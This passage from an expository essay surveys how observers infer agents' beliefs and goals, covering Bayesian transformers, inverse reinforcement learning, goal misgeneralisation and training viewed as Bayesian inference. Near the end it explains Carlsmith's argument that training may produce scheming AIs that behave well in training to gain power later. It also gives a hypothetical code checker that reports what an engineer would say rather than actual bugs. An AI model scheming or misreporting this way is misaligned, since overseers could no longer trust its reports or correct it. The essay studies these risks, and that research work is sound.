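In the first task, the rule pairs 20 inputs with 20 outputs, one to one, and the sequence reveals the pairs one at a time. After 12 pairs, a new input is equally likely to go with any of the remaining eight outputs, so the correct forecast has an entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of 3 bits. The entropy of the transformer's forecasts was within about 0.003 bits of the correct value on average. The network can match the posterior without representing any of the roughly 2.4 × 10^18 possible pairings, by ruling out the outputs that have already appeared and treating the rest as equally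 likely.

The second task has no such shortcut. Each sequence comes from a new hidden Markov model with five hidden states, and a header gives that model's probabilities. The transformer has to revise its forecast after each symbol while the hidden state keeps changing. Its average error was 0.000075 bits on sequences of 20 steps, the training length, and 0.029 bits on sequences of 50. The error grew gradually, with no jump after step 20, which suggests the network had learned a procedure it could keep repeating.

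Agarwal and colleagues also looked at how the network does this. They found that in the pairing task, the outputs of attention (the operation that moves information between positions in the sequence) lie along a smooth curve, ordered by the entropy of the correct forecast. This is only incomplete evidence about what an observer can decode, because any set of eight remaining outputs has an entropy of 3 bits, so a position on the curve doesn't identify which eight remain.

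The causal evidence comes from removing parts of the network. Removing any single layer increased the error more than tenfold, and one attention component in the first layer mattered more than any other. The forecasts evidently depend on these parts, but this experiment can't show that a layer carries a posterior. Removing a layer would also ruin the forecasts if the layer only copied symbols to where another layer needed them.

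A version trained without attention in its last two layers had an error of 0.0016 bits on 20-step sequences, which is worse than the full network's but very small. On 50-step sequences its error was 1.79 bits, while the greatest possible uncertainty about five symbols is 2.32 bits. Tests at only the training length of 20 steps would have made both networks look close to Bayesian.

The same experiments limit what we can conclude from the bandit agents. LSTMs did well on the pairing task but failed on the task with changing hidden states, with an error of 0.41 bits, at least with Agarwal and colleagues' training. In Mikulik and colleagues' tasks, the hidden probabilities stay fixed throughout an episode, so a running summary such as a tally is enough. So an agent that is nearly Bayesian about a fixed payout may be far from Bayesian when payouts drift.

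Replacing an internal signal is a more specific test than deleting a layer. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) reports such a test in transformers that infer a regression rule from examples. Replacing the keys, which help determine what attention retrieves, showed that summaries formed in earlier layers control what later layers extract from the prompt. The paper's theory predicts that extra layers help only with certain priors. They help with a tree-like prior because the first measurement determines which branch to examine next. They bring no advantage with a bell-curve prior, since the best second measurement is the same whatever the first one finds.

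### Changing a belief and checking two forecasts

If a signal works as a belief about a hidden cause, changing the signal should change every forecast that depends on that cause, and by the right amounts. *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) tested this in 45 transformers with 4,051 parameters each.

Their sequences consist of groups of three symbols, in random order. One symbol gives the value of a cause, plus or minus, and the other two give the values of its effects. Each effect matches the cause with a probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the context, and each context has its own symbols. At 0.8, one plus effect makes the odds of a plus cause 4 to 1, two make them 16 to 1, and one plus and one minus leave them even. In one context, the researchers never trained the transformer to predict the cause after both effects,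 so it had to apply the method from the other two contexts.

After the attention step, Mohammadpour and Franke found a direction in the activations that represents which way the evidence points but not how strong it is. Attention averages the symbols, so two plus effects give the same value along this direction as one. The strength comes from the final normalisation step, which divides the activations by their overall size. That size is smaller after two effects than after one, so the same signal has more influence on the forecast. A researcher who had probed only the activations after attention would have missed the confidence of the belief.

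They then pushed the activations along this direction after a single effect and checked the forecasts for the cause and the other effect, which Bayes' rule links. In the 0.8 context, if the probability of a plus cause goes from 80% to 94%, the probability that the other effect is plus should go from 68% to 76%. The transformers' forecasts moved together approximately as the rule requires, most accurately in the 0.9 context. This is stronger evidence than a change in one forecast, because a direction that only made one symbol more likely would be unlikely to move the other forecast by the right amount.

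The held-out context is a transfer test like those psychologists gave to people. The transformers did well after one effect, but after two matching effects their predictions were less confident than they should have been. The activations had shrunk only 67% as much as in the other contexts, so the signal was amplified too little. The mechanism explains both the successful transfer and the error. It depends on the three-symbol structure of the groups, and Mohammadpour and Franke did not test whether it would count correctly with a third effect.

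In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) used a similar intervention on beliefs about two interacting agents. Each "agent" is a simple machine with a hidden state, and each machine's outputs are the other's inputs. A transformer trained on their joint output represented its beliefs about the two machines in separate parts of its activations. Replacing the belief about one machine with a belief from a different sequence closed about 98% of the gap between the transformer's forecast and the Bayesian forecast for the new belief. The intervention did not work well for some other pairs of machines.

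Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any process with two streams of symbols can be described as two agents responding to each other. An "agent" in this sense has inputs, outputs and a memory, but need not have a goal. A predictor's ability to hold separate beliefs about separate agents is therefore less significant than it might seem.

### One belief state, three outputs

These experiments support the mechanistic reading for some small networks. They provide more direct evidence than the animal recordings because researchers can change the signal and observe the effect. To see what a belief state would tell us about goals, suppose a probe worked perfectly on a bandit agent.

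Both arms start with uniform priors. Arm A has won on both of its two pulls, and arm B on one of its two. The coin-flip formula from the first section, with wins in place of heads, gives a posterior mean of 0.75 for A and 0.5 for B. The full posteriors imply an 80% chance that A is the better arm.

Three systems could hold exactly these beliefs. A forecaster reports each arm's chance of paying out. A reward maximiser pulls the arm more likely to pay, and a reward minimiser pulls the arm less likely to pay. The table shows what each system does with one pull left, when the maximiser and minimiser have no reason to explore. The last column shows what each would do if arm A had also lost three more times.

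| System | Arm A: 2 wins, 0 losses | Arm A: 2 wins, 3 losses |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | A 75%, B 50% | A 43%, B 50% |
| Reward maximiser | Pulls A | Pulls B |
| Reward minimiser | Pulls B | Pulls A |

All three systems update correctly on the new evidence, using the same rule, and differ only in their output rule. A probe for the posterior, however accurate, would give the same result for each, so we could not use it to identify the system. The minimiser is Bayes-optimal for a reward of −1 per payout, just as the maximiser is for its own reward.

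The simulation test would distinguish the minimiser from the maximiser because it compares outputs as well as states. Translating the minimiser's states into the maximiser's would be easy, but the two would pull different arms. Mikulik and colleagues had to choose a reward before they could build the Bayes-optimal agent for comparison. The LSTMs' outputs matched that agent's, which shows that they were good at earning that reward in those tasks. From this we can learn something about what the LSTMs do with their beliefs, but not whether they had learned to pursue the reward or something that always went along with it in training.

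A system's memory can still give some evidence about its objective. A forecaster that only has to report on arm A doesn't need to track arm B, and if its memory has lost B's record, it can't adjust its choices to that record. Finding B's record in memory is weaker evidence that the objective involves B, because a network may keep information it never uses, as the untrained LSTMs did. The training objective can also affect how clearly the beliefs appear. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) compares agents' internal states with Bayes-optimal ones on tasks that include two-armed bandits, and argues that the match is closer when agents are trained to predict as well as to earn reward.

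### Neutrality towards risk and ambiguity

Once somebody has specified the reward, calling an agent "Bayes-optimal" does imply something about its objective. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, explain that such an agent is neutral towards both risk and ambiguity. Under risk, the outcome is uncertain but the agent knows the probabilities. Under ambiguity, the agent lacks some of the information it would need to calculate them.

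Suppose an agent chooses between two boxes and receives the value of a marble drawn from the one it picks. The first box contains ten white marbles worth nothing. The second contains five green marbles worth +1 and five red ones worth −1. Both boxes have an expected reward of 0, so a Bayes-optimal agent is indifferent between them. Grau-Moya and colleagues describe a risk-sensitive agent that values each box by this formula:

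value = expected reward + β × variance of the reward

The second box has a variance of 1, so if β is −1, the box's value is −1 and the agent takes the white marbles. If β is positive, the agent prefers the gamble. Both agents can have perfectly accurate beliefs about the marbles, but neither is Bayes-optimal for this reward, because that requires β to be 0.

Risk neutrality depends on the units of the reward. Suppose an agent's reward is the square root of the number of coins it collects. It will prefer 4 coins for certain to an even chance of 9 coins or none, because a reward of 2 is better than an average of 1.5. The gamble offers more coins on average, so an observer who counted coins would call the agent risk-averse, even though it is Bayes-optimal for its own reward.

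Aversion to ambiguity is harder to express as a preference about rewards. Suppose one box holds five green and five red marbles, and another holds green and red marbles in unknown proportions. Many people prefer the first box when green wins a prize. If they have a single prior, this implies they expect fewer than half of the second box's marbles to be green. They should switch to the second box when red wins instead, but many still choose the first. An agent that considers several priors and assumes the worst will choose the first box both times. If its priors put the share of green at 30% and 70%, the second box offers a 30% chance of winning in the worst case, whichever colour wins. A Bayes-optimal agent would average over its uncertainty, so it would never prefer the first box both times.

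Ordinary training on average reward pushes agents towards risk neutrality. Grau-Moya and colleagues produced other attitudes to risk by changing agents' training experience. To make an agent risk-averse, they made high-value outcomes less likely. Under their formula with β = −1, an even chance of +1 or −1 becomes a 12% chance of +1 and an 88% chance of −1, and the average reward falls from 0 to −0.76. An agent that learns from such draws will avoid the gamble even when the draws are fair again. As with the two smoke alarms, its choices between these boxes fit two explanations. Either the agent has accurate beliefs and dislikes risk, or it expects bad luck and cares only about average reward.

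Without the change, the agents were almost risk-neutral. Grau-Moya and colleagues suspect the small departure from neutrality was a side effect of the training algorithm. A departure that small is therefore weak evidence that anyone intended an agent to be cautious.

To study ambiguity, the researchers first trained 20 agents on boxes of red, white and green marbles. These agents gave differing value estimates for boxes that contained unfamiliar colours. Another agent based its choices on those estimates, and it also trained on boxes with blue marbles, which the 20 had never seen. The researchers trained two versions of this agent and tested them on boxes with yellow marbles, which were new to all the agents. The version for which each blue marble had lost it a point in training tended to avoid boxes with many yellow marbles, while the version that had earned points from blue marbles tended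 to choose them. Both versions had trained to maximise average reward, and neither had any information about what a yellow marble was worth.

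## Inferring an agent's beliefs and goals from its behaviour

The researchers who trained the bandit and marble agents knew the rewards because they chose them. An observer who doesn't know an agent's reward has to infer it from the agent's actions. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000, searches for a reward function that would explain those actions.

### From actions to rewards

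The search needs an assumption about how well the agent pursues its reward. A common one is that the agent usually takes the better option but sometimes slips, and slips more often when the options are close in value:

odds of choosing a over b = exp[(Q(a) − Q(b)) / σ]

Here Q(a) is the total reward the agent can expect after action a, and σ is the amount of noise in its choices. Suppose a driver takes the motorway on three trips out of four and a back road on the fourth. The odds are 3 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.10, so the observer concludes that the motorway is worth about 1.10σ more to the driver than the back road. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application. It used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer travellers' preferences, and it improved the quality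 of recommended routes by 16% to 24%.

Getting the noise level wrong does little harm because, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, it only rescales the inferred reward. An observer who assumes that σ is 1 when it is 0.5 will infer that the motorway's reward is higher by 1.10 instead of 0.55, but will still rank the roads correctly.

Systematic errors are more serious. If the driver avoids the back road because they wrongly believe it is closed, the observer will infer a preference for motorways. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a proof by Skalse and Abate that a wrong model of how an agent behaves almost always leads to inferring the wrong reward. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that methods that allow for people's errors have usually assumed that a person's policy stays the same over time.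 But a driver new to the area may try a slow road just to find out how slow it is, and an observer could easily mistake this for a preference.

Even a perfectly rational agent's behaviour fits many rewards. Suppose the warehouse robot from the first section has to choose between two corridors, and the left one leads to its dock. It might get a reward of 1 on reaching the dock one step later, which is worth 0.9 in advance if each step of delay takes 10% off a reward's value. Or it might get 0.9 for entering the left corridor and nothing at the dock. Either way, going left is worth 0.9. Rawat and Rust give the general rule. If β is the discount factor (0.9 here) and h is any function that assigns a number to each state, the reward r leads to the same behaviour as:

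r′(state, action) = r(state, action) + β × expected h(next state) − h(state)

In the robot's case, h is 1 at the dock and 0 elsewhere. If a builder swapped the corridors' destinations and the robot knew, a robot rewarded at the dock would go right, while one rewarded for entering the left corridor would still go left. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing an agent in two environments is enough to identify its reward, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. But this works only if the observer is right about how the agent turns rewards into actions.

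### Goals and planning errors

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an observer can conclude about an agent's preferences without knowing how rational the agent is. The paper divides an agent into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. It also assumes that the observer knows exactly how the agent behaves in every situation, so more observations cannot help.

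Every possible reward fits the behaviour if we pair it with a suitable planner. A chess player who loses every game may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well. If an assistant tries to help such a player without knowing the planner, then whatever it does, there is a compatible reward under which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

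Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Three absurd explanations of the chess player do very well on this measure:

- The planner makes the player's actual moves whatever the reward is, and the reward is always zero.
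- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for each move the player actually makes and 0 for any other.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for each move the player actually makes and 0 for any other.

Each of these programs is a description of the player's behaviour with a few extra lines of code. No explanation can be much shorter, because any planner and reward that fit the behaviour must generate it. A realistic explanation is probably longer, since it has to specify the size of every bias. For example, it has to explain why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that realistic explanations are longer, but do not prove it.

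Their other result does not depend on that step. We can take any explanation of an agent's behaviour, reverse the sign of the reward, and have the planner reverse it back before using it. The behaviour is identical and the program is hardly any longer. So even for a correct account of what someone wants, there is an alternative that is about as simple and says they want the opposite.

The simplest planner and reward may be strange because the simplest theory of a person would describe neurons instead of planners and rewards. But even an observer with a complete theory of the neurons would need some way to decide which parts count as the goal. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, compares the problem with two theories of gravity that make identical predictions, so that a physicist can use either. For an assistant, however, it matters a great deal whether a player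 wants to win or lose, because the assistant would do opposite things in the two cases.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs what they call normative assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People evidently share some of these, since they often agree about what others want. Psychologists who use prior–cost metamers also rely on the assumption that someone who holds a prior and a cost separately will relearn them separately.

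More data can replace some assumptions. *Supervised Reward Inference* describes a method that learns how behaviour relates to rewards instead of assuming it. The method requires examples with known rewards, and the agent of interest has to make the same kinds of mistakes as the agents in those examples.

### Agents and devices

Inverse reinforcement learning will find a reward to fit the behaviour of anything, including a falling stone. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposed a way to check first whether a system is well described as having a goal. It treats "agent" and "device" as two hypotheses about the system. A device follows a rule that maps its situation directly to an action, while an agent takes actions that serve some goal. The observer starts with even odds and updates them by Bayes' rule, according to how probable each hypothesis made the observed behaviour.

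In the test by Orseau and colleagues, a triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's rule could depend on the triangle's last move and on what was in front of it, which allows 4^24 rules. An agent headed for one of the four balloons by the shortest route, with occasional wrong moves. The odds in the table follow from the probabilities they report.

| Path | Better description | Odds in its favour |
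|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | more than 200 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | about 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | about 98,000 to 1 |
| 100 random moves | Device | about 12 to 1 |

The wandering path to the blue balloon got higher odds than the direct path to the magenta one because the blue balloon was hard to reach, and a simple rule would have been unlikely to get there.

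The result depends on which goals the observer considers. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to a different one. "Agent" was by far the better description when Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals, but "device" was much better when they did not.

A high probability of being an agent also does not imply that the system plans or holds beliefs. Orseau and colleagues discuss the policy network from the Go program AlphaGo, which can play well by reacting to the current position, without searching ahead. Describing the network mechanically would take a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple. In this test, the observer does the Bayesian reasoning. The observer also assumes that the agent knows the layout of the grid, so a triangle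 that wanted the red balloon but was mistaken about the balloon's location could look like a device, or like an agent with a different goal.

### Beliefs revealed by a change of action

The reverse problem, inferring beliefs when the goal is known, is easier. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players that assumed a server wants to win the game. With some further assumptions about the form of the players' beliefs, this was enough to infer how they thought the direction of a serve affected their chances.

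Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains a more general technique with the example of an agent that chooses between two treatments, when a hidden variable determines which one works. Suppose the patient's infection is either bacterial or viral, an antibiotic works only on bacteria and an antiviral works only on viruses. The agent's only goal is to cure as many patients as possible. An experimenter controls the share of patients with bacterial infections, tells the agent what it is, and gradually raises it. If the agent switches from the antiviral to the antibiotic when the share reaches 25%, it must expect the two treatments to cure equally many patients at that point:

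0.25 × antibiotic's cure rate = 0.75 × antiviral's cure rate

The agent therefore behaves as if the antibiotic's cure rate is three times the antiviral's, for example 90% against 30%. The observer needs to know the agent's goal to reach this conclusion, because an agent that thought both treatments cured 90% of the infections they target, but cared a third as much about curing viral infections as bacterial ones, would switch at the same point.

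One switch gives only the ratio of the two cure rates. Richens and Everitt proved that an observer can learn much more by mixing many pairs of interventions and finding where the agent switches in each mixture. An intervention here means setting a variable in the environment from outside, or hiding some information from the agent. If the agent responds optimally to every intervention in a large family, an observer can infer from its choices which variables affect its utility, how they are connected, and their probabilities. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the recovered model is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to how far the agent falls short of optimal, as long as that shortfall is small.

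The theorem has restrictive conditions. The observer must know the utility, the agent must know which intervention is in force, and the agent's decision must not affect the other variables that determine its utility. The agent must also keep performing well after each intervention, which rules out simple systems. Levine gives the example of a thermostat rewired to an air conditioner, which calls for more output when the room gets cold and so makes it colder. Levine also notes that the theorem does not establish whether the agent represents the recovered model internally. In the terms of the first section, the theorem supports a behavioural reading, although over a far wider range of conditions than most behavioural evidence.

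### When money is worth more in one outcome

Economists have long used bets to measure people's beliefs, on the assumption that everyone wants money. But a person may value money more in some outcomes than in others, which economists call state-dependent utility. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed by a neurological illness. She privately thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. Money would be worth more to her if he recovered, because they could enjoy it together.

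If his recovery would make money worth three times as much to her, she would pay up to 25 cents for a ticket that pays €1 if he recovers. The possible gain of 75 cents counts triple and has a 10% chance, which exactly balances the 90% chance of losing 25 cents. An observer who assumed that money was worth the same to her either way would conclude that she gave him a 25% chance of recovery.

Some theorists see no problem here, because the 25% figure predicts her bets correctly. Tsakas replies that people often want to know a belief for reasons other than predicting bets. An investor who asks a property expert about future house prices, for example, doesn't care how the expert would bet.

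Tsakas's solution is to ask her to bet on something related that she has no stake in. Suppose her husband joins a drug trial in which he has a 50% chance of receiving a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, it makes no difference to her which one he got. The observer can therefore offer her bets on the placebo that count only if he recovers, and others that count only if he does not. Suppose these reveal that she would put the chance that he had the placebo at 25% if he recovered and at 56.25% if he did not. The observer can then work out her original belief:

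1. Her overall probability for the placebo is 50%. This is a weighted average of 25% and 56.25% only if she gives him a 20% chance of recovering in the trial.
2. Her probability that he gets the placebo and also recovers is therefore 20% × 25%, which is 5%.
3. Dividing by the 50% chance of the placebo gives a 10% chance of recovery on the placebo. The placebo has no effect, so this is also her belief about his chances without the trial.

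Once her belief is known, ordinary bets show that money is worth three times as much to her if he recovers. The method separates her beliefs from her values only if several conditions hold. Once his health is known, she must not care whether he got the drug or the placebo, as she would if the drug had serious side effects. She must think the drug makes some difference, since otherwise both her answers would be 50% whatever she believed about his recovery. She must also want the money, and she must update by Bayes' rule unless the observer has other data with which to correct for her errors.

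### A known goal and an unknown choice

Even an observer who knows an agent's goal, and knows that its beliefs about its current environment are correct, may be unable to predict what it will do in a new one. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, proved when this happens. They make three main assumptions:

- The agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world and chose the action with the highest expected utility under that model.
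- The agent is "grounded" in the training environment, which means that it is right about the effects of every available action there.
- The observer can see the results of each action in training, including the utility.

The observer has to predict how the agent will respond to an intervention that changes the environment after training. Unlike in Richens and Everitt's theorem, the observer does not see how the agent responds to interventions.

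In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, which we can call the tablet and the injection. Blood pressure also affects whether patients recover. In training, 60% of patients recover with the tablet and 40% with the injection, so the system prefers the tablet. It is then used to choose treatments for patients who all take another drug that makes their blood pressure healthy, whereas only 40% of the patients in training had healthy blood pressure.

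Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that match the training data perfectly. The recovery rates below follow from their equations.

| | Tablet | Injection |
|---|---|---|
| In training, under both models | 60% | 40% |
| After the change, under the model that favours the tablet | 80% | 20% |
| After the change, under the model that favours the injection | 40% | 80% |
| Full range that the training data allow after the change | 40% to 100% | 20% to 80% |

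The models agree about patients whose blood pressure was already healthy, because the new drug changes nothing for them. They disagree about the other 60%. Nobody saw how those patients would have responded with healthy blood pressure, so the data cannot determine which model is correct. The system may have learned either model, and its behaviour in training would be the same.

The theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out an action. When the outcome is simply recovery or no recovery and the agent has no other information about the patient, the observer can rule out the injection if:

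P(healthy pressure and recovery, with tablet) > P(healthy pressure and recovery, with injection) + P(unhealthy pressure, with injection)

The left side is the lowest recovery rate the tablet could have after the change, if none of the patients with unknown responses recover. The right side is the highest rate the injection could have, if all of them do. In the example, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the observer cannot rule out the injection. The observer cannot rule out the tablet either. If 90% of patients already had healthy blood pressure, and 70% of all patients had both healthy pressure and a recovery with the tablet, compared with 40% with the injection, the left side would be 0.7 and the right side would be 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. The observer would then know that the system would not choose the injection.

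The condition is exact, so no analysis of the same data could do better. Observations from other environments, or knowledge about what causes what, can narrow the range. But if the agent learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, the observer can never rule out any action.

The example so far assumes that the system's goal is to maximise recoveries and that the observer knows this. Bellot and colleagues also consider a system that has learned a substitute goal, such as its own idea of a healthy patient. If that idea agrees with at least 90% of actual recoveries, the training data still guarantee that the tablet is at most 64 percentage points worse than the injection, compared with 40 when the observer knows the goal exactly. If the observer knows nothing about how the substitute relates to recovery, the data guarantee nothing.

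### Two goals that training does not separate

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent remains competent in a new environment but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. The best-known demonstration, by Langosco and colleagues (2022), used a video game called CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the end of the level (recounted in *Institutional AI*, 2026).

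Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in other games. Agents that had learned to find cheese in the top right-hand corner of a maze went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. In another game, agents needed keys to open chests and had trained with twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, they collected every key, although they could use only half of them.

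*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) uses Orseau and colleagues' framework to decide what counts as pursuing a goal. Under its definition, a policy misgeneralises if it earns little of the intended reward and a goal-directed description explains its behaviour better than a description without goals. The paper does not formally define how little reward is little enough.

The CoinRun agents were not coin-seekers with accurate beliefs, but it is less clear what they were. An agent that wanted coins but was certain that they were always at the far end would also run past one. An agent with reflexes for running right and jumping over obstacles might do the same. An observer could begin to distinguish these explanations by giving the agents many levels in which they could learn that the coin had moved.

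Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the general problem formally in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both in every training condition. If the goals call for very different behaviour in other conditions, a training method that accepts any agent that performs optimally in training may produce one that pursues the unintended goal there.

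Suppose developers train a system to judge whether computer code is correct, and an engineer marks its answers. Even if the engineer never makes a mistake in training, the system could learn either to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer will say. The difference appears only when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to notice. Both systems may detect the bug, so measuring the accuracy of their beliefs would not show which one would report it honestly.

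This result assumes that training does not favour some agents over others that perform equally well. Real training methods do favour some agents, in ways researchers understand poorly, so an ambiguous environment makes misgeneralisation possible but not inevitable. Friedl and colleagues also point out that Bellot and colleagues' limits for substitute goals apply only if the substitute remains correlated with the intended goal after the change. In CoinRun, moving the coin broke that correlation.

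*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that ordinary training on average reward is vulnerable to this problem even when some training situations separate the two goals, if those situations are rare enough. If the coin were away from the end in 1 level out of 1,000, an agent that always ran to the end and missed those coins would still earn 99.9% of the possible reward, so training would do little to correct it. The proposed remedy is to minimise the agent's largest expected shortfall in any level instead of its average shortfall, so that missing a coin counts fully however rare the level is. The proof that this method is robust still requires developers to include levels that separate the goals, which is difficult if nobody has thought of the unintended goal.

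Researchers have also begun to ask which of the goals that fit the training data an agent will learn. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as the problem of predicting an agent's behaviour in unfamiliar environments from how it was trained. The study covers more than 100 training procedures, compared with the handful of games in the 2022 work, and tests the agents from each procedure in over 250 new environments.

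## Training described as a Bayesian update

When several goals fit an agent's training equally well, the training method helps determine which one the agent learns. Some researchers describe the training method itself in Bayesian terms. They make two separate claims, one about the functions that networks learn by gradient descent and the other about the reinforcement learning that developers use to adjust language models.

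### Gradient descent and random guessing

Stochastic gradient descent starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the loss on a few training examples at a time. An impractically slow alternative would be to keep drawing random weights until a network fits all the examples. This guessing method is a form of Bayesian inference. The prior probability of a function is how often random weights produce it. The likelihood is 1 if the function fits the training data and 0 if it doesn't, so the functions that fit keep their relative probabilities.

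Suppose three in a billion random settings of the weights make the warehouse robot from the first section seek red doors, and one in a billion makes it seek its charging dock. If these are the only two behaviours that fit the training data, guessing weights until they fit the data will produce a red-door seeker 75% of the time.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether gradient descent finds functions in these same proportions. In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers learned to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using 10,000 training images. They trained the network a million times, each time from new random weights, and counted two trained networks as the same function if they gave the same answers on 100 other images. This allows about 1.3 × 10^30 different functions. Drawing random weights until a network fit all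 10,000 training images was infeasible, so they estimated the posterior by drawing a million samples from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches a random network exactly only if the network's layers are infinitely wide.

Both methods found the same 913 functions, which accounted for 97.70% of the probability under gradient descent and 99.96% under the Bayesian posterior. A few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability in each case. The average error on the 100 images was 1.88% for gradient descent and 1.61% for the posterior. The two methods also agreed fairly well for other architectures, other versions of gradient descent, and data that included film reviews and pictures of clothes. Mingard and colleagues conclude that networks generalise well mainly because random weights tend to produce simple functions, and that gradient descent makes only a secondary contribution.

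For the most common functions, the two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten. This is close agreement for probabilities that vary over hundreds of orders of magnitude, but too loose to predict what the robot will learn. If gradient descent favoured the dock by a factor of ten, the odds of a red-door seeker would fall from 3:1 to 3:10, and most robots would seek the dock.

The prior in this account combines the distribution of starting weights with the architecture that turns weights into functions. Mingard and colleagues cite earlier work in which reasonable changes to the starting distribution had little effect on the prior. But starting every network with all its weights at zero would produce nothing like a sample from the posterior.

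*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) makes an older claim that sounds similar but concerns a single training run in which the step size never shrinks. The weights approach a good solution and then bounce around it, and with the right settings the places they visit approximate a posterior. Mingard and colleagues instead compared the solutions that separate runs reach.

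On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, readers argued about whether to call the 2020 result "Bayesian" at all. One critic accepted that gradient descent resembles random sampling, but thought the word "Bayesian" distracted from this and suggested something quite different. A member of the research team replied that the word was one way of saying that gradient descent finds functions roughly in proportion to the volume of weight settings that produce them, but conceded that it could be mildly misleading. The critic's objection is reasonable, because training can be Bayesian without the trained network being Bayesian.

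### Larger training sets and smaller gaps

Later experiments measured guessing more directly, with conflicting results. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) drew random networks until they found some that fitted a small training set. Making the networks wider improved those trained by gradient descent but hardly affected the guessed ones, so gradient descent must have a bias of its own. Yang and colleagues estimated the volumes with techniques from molecular simulation and found that typical networks with low training loss often generalised as well as trained ones.

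Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the first study used at most 32 training examples and the second used far more. They tested training sets of sizes in between, using networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. They estimated how many weight settings gave each combination of training and test accuracy, which took up to three weeks of computing per network. For the smallest of their three networks, the table compares the typical setting that fits all the training images with the result of gradient descent.

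| Training images | Digits: random setting | Digits: gradient descent | Clothes: random setting | Clothes: gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The gap on digits fell from 30 percentage points to 13.5, which may explain why Mingard and colleagues found so little difference with 10,000 images. But in a deeper network, the gap grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images. Equal accuracy would also be weaker evidence than a match between functions, because a robot that seeks the dock and one that seeks the red door perform equally well in the original warehouse.

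Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, call the claim that training samples exactly from the Bayesian posterior "likely false" for real networks. Gradient descent moves quickly where the loss is steep and slowly where it is shallow, so even in a simple bowl-shaped valley the final weights are not distributed as the posterior requires. They find a weaker claim more plausible, namely that training reaches each low-loss region roughly in proportion to the region's share of the prior, however the weights are distributed within it. As some support for this, they trained a network to fit its training images but do badly on certain others, and it ended up in a smaller region than a network trained normally.

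These regions are extremely small. Scherlis and Belrose estimate the chance of randomly drawing a network that behaves like Pythia 31M, a very small language model, at about 1 in 10^360,000,000. An error of one part in a million in that exponent would change the probability by a factor of 10^360. Such estimates can reveal large differences in volume, but they would be little use for choosing between two goals whose volumes differ by a factor of three.

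### Counting possible goals

Even without exact volumes, a tendency towards simple functions might seem to favour some kinds of goal over others. The best-known argument of this sort is about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith points out that an AI with almost any long-term goal might have a reason to scheme, whereas an AI that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. On this argument, more possible schemers than non-schemers do well in training, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

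Carlsmith also discusses a version based on simplicity. Because so many goals would motivate scheming, training can select a very simple one. He warns that the two versions are easy to confuse, because the set of all schemers' goals may be simple to describe even if each goal is complicated.

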